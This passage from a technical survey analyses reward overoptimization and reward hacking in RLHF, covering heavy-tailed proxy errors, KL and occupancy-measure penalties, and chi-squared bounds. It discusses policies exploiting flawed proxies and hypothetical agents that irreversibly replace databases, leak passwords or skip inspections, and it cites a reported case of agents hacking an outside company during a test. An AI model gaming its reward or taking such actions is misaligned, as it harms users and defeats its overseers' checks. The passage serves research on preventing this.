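The most recent measurements, published by Aouad and colleagues in September 2026, vary the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (a distance of 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy.

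Their limit on gains, described earlier, grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats. The peak gold rewards followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. This curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were wrong. Curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$. With either curve, the benefit of more data grows very slowly. In theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37% if every reply is admissible for every prompt.

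The useful KL budget grows slowly too. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\ln M$, because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the number of comparisons adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget. If 100,000 comparisons justified a budget of 10 nats, a budget of 20 nats would require 2.2 billion. The experiments support this advice only indirectly, because the fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The researchers also found each peak using the gold reward, which a designer doesn't have.

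The theorem limits gains but does not predict a decline. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show that such gains are achievable can't be overoptimized. It scores each reply at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a reply that nobody has compared gets only the average score. For any policy chosen from the data, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward. Distance beyond the useful budget adds no gain but does no harm.

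True performance therefore declines only if the proxy overrates some replies, and ordinary training can produce such a proxy. Reward models usually learn by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. If each reply had a separate score and an unusual reply won the only comparison it appeared in, its best-fitting score would be infinite, even if the label was wrong. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that maximum likelihood leads to overoptimization in this simplified setting when data are limited. Real reward models give similar replies similar scores, which makes such extreme errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

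### What gold rewards leave out

The gold reward also comes from a model and can be wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which received a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

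Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, because both are language models with similar training, and this kind of experiment can't detect errors they share. It also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues think may be the larger part of the problem. The textbook describes a design somewhat closer to human judgement, though it still measures agreement with labels. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, train one reward model on each half, and use the second model to check policies optimized against the first.

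All these experiments used short replies to single prompts. Coste and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens per reply, Rafailov and colleagues 512, and Aouad and colleagues 1,024. A bad reply received a low score and had no further effects, unlike a blocked ramp in the traffic simulator.

The scores are also averages, so a rare disaster would hardly affect them. If a policy produced a disastrous reply once in 10,000 times, and the gold model scored it 10 standard deviations below normal, the average gold reward would fall by only 0.001 standard deviations. Rafailov and colleagues tested their models on 256 prompts. With one reply to each, the chance of seeing such a failure would be about 2.5%.

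## What happens when the proxy's errors have heavy tails?

The KL bounds on average harm and average error hold only if extreme values are rare enough under the reference policy. When they are not, the entropy inequality gives no bound, but a better argument might still exist. Kwa and colleagues proved that none does. They call a proxy reward $r$ heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential:

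$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(r>t)=\infty\qquad\text{for every } a>0$$

Power laws such as $1/t^2$ meet this condition, as does $e^{-\sqrt t}$, but normal and exponential distributions do not. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$. With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small change in the average proxy reward.

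### Large scores at almost no distance

The proof constructs such a policy from a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. The construction raises the total probability of replies scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. It multiplies the probability of each of these replies by one factor and scales down all other replies by another. The replies above the threshold score at least $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average score.

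Suppose the proxy's scores for the reference policy's replies start at 1, and the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The average score is then 2, and replies that score above one million average two million. Raising the probability of those replies from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds about 200 to the average score and moves the policy 0.0017 nats from the reference. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires a smaller distance.

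| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | $10^{-12}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| 100 million | $10^{-16}$ | 1 in a million | 200 | 0.00002 |

The average can also grow while the distance shrinks. With a threshold of 10 billion and a new probability of one in 100,000, the average rises by 200,000 at a distance of 0.0003 nats.

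The divergence is roughly the new probability of a high score times the logarithm of how much that probability has grown. As $t$ rises, the required probability shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, while the logarithm grows only like $\ln t$, so the product goes to zero. If scores followed an exponential distribution, the logarithm would grow like $t$ and offset the shrinking probability, so the product would not go to zero. Adding 200 to the average of an exponential distribution that starts with an average of 1 requires a divergence of at least about 195 nats.

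A language model chooses tokens, so Kwa and colleagues also had to show that some set of token probabilities produces the required distribution of scores. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore scale the probability of each whole reply by a factor that depends on its score, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution of replies. Replies with the same score keep their relative frequencies, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their distributions of scores.

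The formula for the best penalized policy also fails, because its normalizing constant $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference, is infinite for every $\beta$ when the reward is heavy-tailed. No penalty coefficient gives a best policy, and no KL budget limits the average proxy reward. In practice, a model with a maximum reply length has finitely many possible replies, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover.

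### Lost gains and real harm

By itself, the theorem shows that optimizing the proxy can fail to improve the true reward, not that it makes the true reward much worse. The policy at 0.0017 nats behaves like the reference 99.99% of the time. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, its average can change by at most $0.06\sigma$ in either direction. The average proxy score rises by 200, but the policy is about as good as the reference.

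A tiny divergence can allow great harm only if harm is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. If every reply that scored above one million also did damage equal to its score, the same policy would raise average harm by 200. The theorem does not require harm to be heavy-tailed, and a reply with a very high score can be harmless gibberish.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a case in which optimizing the proxy favors harmful outcomes. Harm follows an exponential distribution, and the proxy's error has a power-law tail that is heavier for more harmful outcomes. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of harm, so the proxy looks unbiased. But the highest scores come increasingly from the most harmful outcomes, so the average true reward falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The distance from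 the reference policy also grows without limit, and because harm is exponentially distributed, a fixed KL budget would still limit the average harm.

### Independent errors

Errors do much less damage if they are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Write the proxy reward as $r=v+x$, where $v$ is the true reward and $x$ is the error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if $v$ and $x$ are independent and light-tailed, and $v$ has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty by taking its weight $\beta$ toward zero makes the average true reward under the best penalized policy grow without limit.

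The reason is clearest when the tails are light enough for $Z$ to be finite at every $\beta$. The optimal policy weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, which equals $e^{v/\beta}$ times $e^{x/\beta}$. If $v$ and $x$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $v$. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy and the same $\beta$, but the policy is farther from the reference. For example, if $v$ and $x$ are both standard normal and $\beta$ is 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2 at a distance of 4 nats, compared with 2 nats for a perfect proxy.

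Kwa and colleagues found that the contrast between light and heavy tails also appears outside the KL setting, in a policy that keeps only replies scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward, heavy-tailed, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true reward, the average true reward returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. When the sum of two independent quantities is extreme, the heavier-tailed one is usually responsible, so the highest scores come from ordinary replies with enormous errors. If the error's tails are light enough, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

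The relative weight of the tails therefore matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the true reward and an independent error both follow power laws, the proxy is an excellent guide among top scorers if the true reward has the heavier tail. A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward is less reassuring. When the true reward is bounded and the errors follow a power law, they estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for selecting the top 14% or a larger share. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

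Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They also show that a weaker condition, an error that averages zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. In their counterexample the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre replies with large errors, so stricter selection can't raise the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

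Dependence between error and true quality may explain why overoptimization occurred in the gold-model experiments even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that replies with large errors may have features that are bad by the true standard. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a simple case with normally distributed scores. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse as n grows. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0. By the paper's approximation, the highest-scoring wrong answer matches the highest-scoring correct one at about 3,000 samples if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, and at about 7 samples if it is 1.5. The paper's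 results on real reward-model scores were consistent with this account.

Some dependence between goal and error is harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, proved that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy raises the goal without limit, whatever their correlation. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany poor outcomes, so selection drives the goal down to its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The tail's weight alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

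### Measuring the tails of reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, and so were Starling's on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The chat model's text is the more relevant test, because the theorem concerns scores under the reference policy.

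Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under the chat model was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. (The printed formulas contain sign errors, and the one for the gain gives 0.019 rather than the printed 0.026.) At the same distance, a policy that produced only the top-scoring one in 630,000 ordinary replies would gain far more.

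These tests measured the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel each other out. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Such measurements can easily mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text by four language models. The index is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The standard fit also gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails, even though the scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds,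 which have no upper limit, the estimates for all four models were zero or slightly negative. Both errors created false signs of heavy tails, so they don't contradict the 2024 finding. But Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

In more recent work, whether a reward model's errors look heavy-tailed also depends on how researchers search for extreme scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that when Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, scored a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems, the top fifth of the scores closely fitted a normal curve. But *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that optimization can find gibberish that the same reward model scores above good answers, although it gives random token sequences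 low scores. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed in ordinary samples even when it makes extreme errors that only optimization finds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to exploit this reward model under a KL penalty. The upper tail of its scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's scores for the same replies rose and then fell. This suggests that the tail measured before training may not describe the scores the policy's replies get later, although a finite sample like this doesn't show that the distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

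In a more controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. But a score of 3 becomes 6,561 when raised to the eighth power, so the change may also have weakened the penalty relative to the reward. The collapse also came as divergence grew, whereas the theorem concerns policies that barely diverge from the reference. The experiment therefore shows that a few huge scores can make training fail, but it doesn't show that training finds the policies in the proof.

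### Bounded rewards

Capping the score removes the failure that the theorem describes. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy 0.0017 nats from the reference policy can raise the average by at most 0.03. In the power-law example, suppose the designer caps scores at 1,000. To add 200 to the average, the construction must make one reply in five reach the maximum, which takes about 2.3 nats, some 1,300 times as much as before.

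Pass-or-fail rewards have this protection automatically, because the checker can't overrate an answer by more than one point. But a wrong answer that passes still gets the same reward as a correct one, and limiting the error in the score doesn't limit the harm the answer does.

The designer must bound the reward for each reply, not the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get nearly all the benefit of this function with almost no KL divergence from the reference, so the best policies under this objective stay close to the reference and gain almost no true reward.

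In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting rewards while training a model with 2 billion parameters. They measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's replies to those of the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons. It won 70.8% when the reward was a smooth S-shaped function of the difference between the reply's score and a reference reply's score, and 0% when scores were clipped to within one standard deviation of their running average. Clipping may have failed because its limits can move as the scores rise. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of bounding rewards to more stable training, so their results don't show that heavy tails caused the low win rates.

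Bounding can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the designers clip the program's profits and losses, a ruinous loss may count no more than a large one. Clipping reduces the proxy's errors where its extreme scores are mistakes, but creates errors where extreme outcomes are real.

### Would training find such a policy?

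The theorem proves only that these policies exist, and training may not reach them. In the example at 0.0017 nats, the reference scores above one million only once in a trillion replies, so training that starts from the reference is unlikely to produce such a score. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing during penalized training, which could allow the true reward to grow too.

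They are less optimistic about a fixed KL budget or target. They imagine a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay within a fixed budget the policy must either lower the quality of its ordinary replies or exploit the proxy less often. Once most of the average score comes from exploits, lowering quality reduces proxy reward less than exploiting less often does, so true reward may fall back to the reference's level. This argument is informal, and they did not test it in training.

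If training did reach such a policy, someone reading a sample of its replies could easily miss the extreme ones, but they would be visible in the scores. About one in ten batches of 1,024 replies would contain a score above one million. A designer who logs each batch's highest score as well as its average could stop the run and inspect the reply that received that score.

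## Can small changes in action have large consequences?

KL divergence compares the actions of two policies, but people care about the consequences. One changed action can lead to a very different future. If an agent deletes the only backup but otherwise behaves exactly like its reference, nearly every situation it meets afterward will be one that the reference would rarely have met. A policy could therefore stay close to its reference in its actions and still reach situations where nobody has checked the proxy.

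Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps, and that in the first step a policy can irreversibly replace a company's database. The reference policy does this in 1% of episodes, and the new policy always does. The two policies act identically in every other situation. The total divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, or 0.0046 nats per step on average. Yet after the first step, 99% of the reference policy's episodes run on the old database and none of the new policy's do, so the two policies spend nearly all their time in different states.

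### Outcomes diverge no more than trajectories

A trajectory is the record of every state and action in an episode, in order. When both policies act in the same environment, the environment's terms cancel out of the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. The divergence between their trajectory distributions, $K$, therefore equals the total divergence of their actions.

Now take any outcome that depends on the trajectory, such as whether the company survives. By the chain rule,

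$$K=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outcomes})+\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trajectories, given the outcome})$$

The last term compares trajectories that lead to the same outcome, and it is never negative, so the outcomes diverge by at most $K$. This is the data-processing inequality. It also covers consequences that arrive long after the last action, provided the rest of the world responds to the same actions in the same way, because its later probabilities then cancel too.

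In the database example, the reference already reaches the new policy's future in 1% of its episodes, so no event, however remote, can become more than 100 times as likely as before. If replacing the database always ruined the company, the reference would ruin it in one episode out of 100, and a designer who ran 500 test episodes would have a 99% chance of seeing it happen.

If a new policy varies its wording in nearly the same way as the reference policy, its episodes scatter over nearly the same futures, even in a highly sensitive environment. One different word in an email may alter every later event in a particular episode, but the reference's own random variation in wording already scatters its episodes over many futures.

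A policy can therefore do great harm at a small measured distance only if at least one of four conditions holds: the distance is an average over steps, the reference already takes the harmful action fairly often, the harm is so large that even a small probability of it matters, or the policy runs in an environment unlike the one where the distance was measured.

### Distance averaged over steps

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the objection with a simulator in which a policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at a typical step, and the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The data-processing inequality implies that the total divergence of the doses was at least as large as the divergence of the glucose levels.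 The divergence of the doses looked small because the comparison was between typical single doses.

They also prove that no penalty on the average per-step divergence between action distributions can guarantee true reward at least as high as the reference's. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every similar divergence, and for any way of scaling the penalty. The proof constructs an environment where the agent sometimes starts in a state that it can leave but never re-enter. In one version, each step counts 1% less than the last, and the chance of leaving at each step is 1% under the reference and 2% under the new policy. Staying earns more true reward, while leaving earns more proxy reward. Elsewhere the two rewards agree, so their correlation under the reference is 0.5. The new policy gains 0.083 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward, with an average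 divergence of only 0.0003 nats per step.

If later steps count for more and departures become proportionately rarer, the average shrinks towards zero while the loss stays about the same, so any given penalty eventually becomes too small to outweigh the proxy gain. But the discounted total stays at about 0.03 nats. At that total, the proxy's average error could rise by as much as 0.5 under the earlier $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound, so a designer who used this bound would have seen that a proxy gain of 0.083 did not establish a real improvement.

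Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$.

The data-processing inequality also connects occupancy measures to actions. Pick step $t$ at random with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and write down the state and action there. What you write down follows the occupancy measure, and it depends only on the trajectory up to that step. Its divergence is therefore at most the divergence that has built up by a random step:

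$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})\le\frac{\text{average per-step divergence of actions}}{1-\gamma}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ in their simulators, and at that value the occupancy divergence can be 100 times the per-step average. For language models, they prove that the two are equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text.

Occupancy measures are also averages over steps, so brief events may barely change them. Suppose the reference policy leaks a password at one step in 1% of its 1,000-step episodes, the new policy does so in every episode, and the leak changes nothing else the agent sees. Without discounting, the leak's share of all steps rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. The KL divergence between the policies' occupancy measures is only 0.004 nats, while the divergence between their trajectory distributions is 4.6 nats.

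Averaging the distance over copies can hide a large total change, just as averaging over steps can. If 1,000 copies of a trading program each have a 1% chance of selling everything at the opening, about ten of them sell on a typical day. If training makes all of them sell, each copy is 4.6 nats from its reference, but the market is affected by all 1,000 copies, whose combined distance is 4,605 nats. The distance for a single copy therefore puts no useful limit on the chance of a crash.

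### Actions that the reference already takes

An irreversible action can be routine, such as an office assistant sending an email. If the reference policy sends a particular kind of email in half of its episodes, a policy that sends it in every episode is only 0.69 nats away.

Harmful plans that need several unusual choices are much farther from the reference policy. Suppose a plan takes ten separate choices, and the reference policy makes each one with probability 0.1, regardless of its earlier choices. A policy that always carries out the plan is 23 nats away from the reference, and one that carries it out half the time is 10.8 nats away. The objection is strongest for harms that follow from a single, fairly ordinary decision.

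Designers can usually find such harms by testing the reference, unless the effects appear late. A maintenance agent might skip an inspection in 1% of its day-long test runs without causing damage during any of them, even if skipping the inspection regularly would wreck the machine within a year. The proxy would look sound on all the behaviour tested. A policy 4.6 nats from the reference on each day's run could then skip every inspection. Over a year the distance would be about 1,680 nats, but a designer who measures single test runs would see only 4.6.

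### Harm that outweighs its small probability

A small divergence can also allow great harm if a rare outcome is bad enough. Suppose an ordinary episode earns one point, a disaster loses a million points, and the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes. The reference averages about zero points per episode. A policy that causes a disaster once in 1,000 episodes loses about 1,000 points per episode on average, yet its divergence from the reference is only 0.006 nats. If the policy may diverge by the full 4.6 nats from the database example, the event bound allows disasters in 38% of episodes.

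### A different environment

Like the event bound, the data-processing argument assumes that both policies face the same environment. A test system might restore the old database after every episode. The designers would then see the reference policy replace the database in 1% of episodes without harm, and conclude that the action is safe. In real use, nothing restores the database. The distance between the policies is still 4.6 nats, but replacing the database now causes harm in 1% of the reference policy's episodes and in all of the new policy's.

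The distance can also change with the mix of situations in which it is measured. In the extreme case, a policy behaves differently from its reference only when it has access to a payment system. If none of the tests provide that access, the measured distance is zero.

Other people may also react to the policy as a whole, not just to its individual actions. If competitors learn that a trading program now always sells at the opening, they may sell a minute earlier. They would not have done so against the reference policy, even on a day when it was about to sell. The probabilities of their actions therefore differ between the two policies and no longer cancel.

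METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test. Such an incident could support or weaken the objection only if someone also measured how far the agents' policy was from the reference policy.

### A guarantee based on chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies to proxies whose correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the reference policy's occupancy measure. This excludes reward functions that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy optimized for a positively correlated proxy as reward hacking only if it does worse than the reference, so merely mediocre policies do not count.

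They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_0}}-1\right)^2\right]$$

which averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from one. In the database example it is about 99. Raising a one-in-a-million outcome to 50% gives about 250,000, compared with a KL divergence of 6.21 nats.

Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. The theorem states that

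$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference, then subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Applying this bound to the remainder and rearranging gives the result.

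By the same inequality, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem therefore rules out a loss only if the policy achieves a large enough share of the greatest proxy gain possible at its distance. The required share is 60% for a correlation of 0.8, 87% for 0.5 and 98% for 0.2.

In the database example, suppose that the proxy equals the true reward while the old database is in place, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the new database, the true reward is always −1 but the proxy is always 2. The correlation is still 0.96 because the reference rarely uses the new database. A policy that always replaces the database gains 1.95 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses 0.99 of true reward, so a designer who looked only at the correlation would be misled. The theorem would require a proxy gain of 2.91 to rule out a loss at this distance, so it correctly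 gives no assurance.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case protection of this approach weak. They treat every reward function with correlation $\rho$ as a possible true reward, work out the one that would be worst for a given policy, and train the policy to do well against it. Their bound is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\rho\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

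In the database example, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues limits the loss to 1.01 standard deviations, and the newer bound limits it to 0.99, which is the actual loss. The newer bound can improve on the older one by more. If the proxy simply rewards using the new database and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the older bound guarantees a true gain of at least 5.0 standard deviations, and the newer one guarantees at least 8.0, which is the actual gain. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method in five environments.

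Both bounds require the new policy to avoid states and actions that the reference never reaches, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad, as Liu and colleagues point out. The designer also needs a value for $\rho$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation $\rho$ is at least 0.9. Checking the error still requires reliable labels on the reference's behaviour.

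### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on actions and on occupancy measures in five environments. Two were the traffic and insulin simulators. The third was a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. The fourth was a small grid game in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth used a language model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

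An occupancy divergence cannot be calculated directly in a large environment, so a second network was trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. If that network is trained perfectly, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, which is enough to compute the penalty. Training alternates between this network and the policy.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for each kind of penalty at its best strength. Each figure is the median of five runs.

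| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
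| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its reference. In the insulin task, a KL penalty on actions didn't produce a policy that beat the reference at any of the 14 strengths tested, whereas the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the best action penalty achieved less than 1% of the corresponding improvement, and the best occupancy penalty achieved 21%.

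At their best strengths, the action penalties in both simulators kept the policy about as good as its reference but allowed almost no improvement. This fits the data-processing inequality, because the total divergence of actions is at least as large as that of the states they lead to, and can be much larger. For example, a policy might shift doses between neighbouring hours with little effect on the patient, but an action penalty would still discourage the change. A penalty strong enough to prevent harm therefore also prevents many useful changes.

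The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers chose using the true reward. In traffic, the best chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −1.15, but a penalty a quarter as strong scored −54.35. With insulin, the strongest penalty of this kind scored −113.3, well below the reference. The theorem implies that a policy that exactly maximized the penalized reward at that strength would have at least as much expected true reward as the reference. Probably the second network estimated the divergence badly or training didn't find the best policy, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the trained policy.

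For the language model, action and occupancy penalties coincide, so the comparison is only between KL and chi-squared. Their best scores were close, but chi-squared was easier to tune. Of the nine strengths tested for each penalty, five beat the reference with chi-squared, spanning a hundredfold range, and two did with KL. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' replies with the reference's. All five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The five KL runs, all at the strength that had worked best, had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 12%.

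### When no penalty strength works

An occupancy penalty helps only if, at some strength, it blocks the hack and still permits real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether such a strength exists in four grid games. For each game, they trained a reference policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the proxy reward in the full game, and a third policy on the true reward. They then looked for a penalty strength at which the policy trained on the true reward would score higher than both of the others on proxy reward minus the penalty.

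When a hack earns more proxy reward than a real improvement, a distance penalty can block the hack and still allow the improvement only if the improvement earns more proxy reward per unit of distance. Suppose the improvement adds 10 points at a distance of 2 and the hack adds 100 points at a distance of 4. The improvement is worth making only if the penalty is below 5 points per unit of distance, but even at 5, the hack still gains 80 points after the penalty. Blocking the hack takes a penalty above 25, which also rules out the improvement and leaves the policy at its reference.

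The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable strength existed. Each policy had two random versions. One chose higher-valued actions more often ("soft"), and the other took a random action 5% of the time.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
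| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable strength existed in 42 of the 160 combinations. It never existed in Rocks and Diamonds, where each diamond adds one point per step and each rock subtracts one, but a switch makes the proxy add ten points for each rock. A strong enough penalty could still have kept the policy from doing worse than the reference, as long as the hack was at some distance from the reference. In most cases, though, it could not also have allowed the full improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues had proved that this can happen even with their own bound. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they constructed an environment where some policy improves on the reference in both proxy and true reward, but the bound does not guarantee an improvement for any policy.

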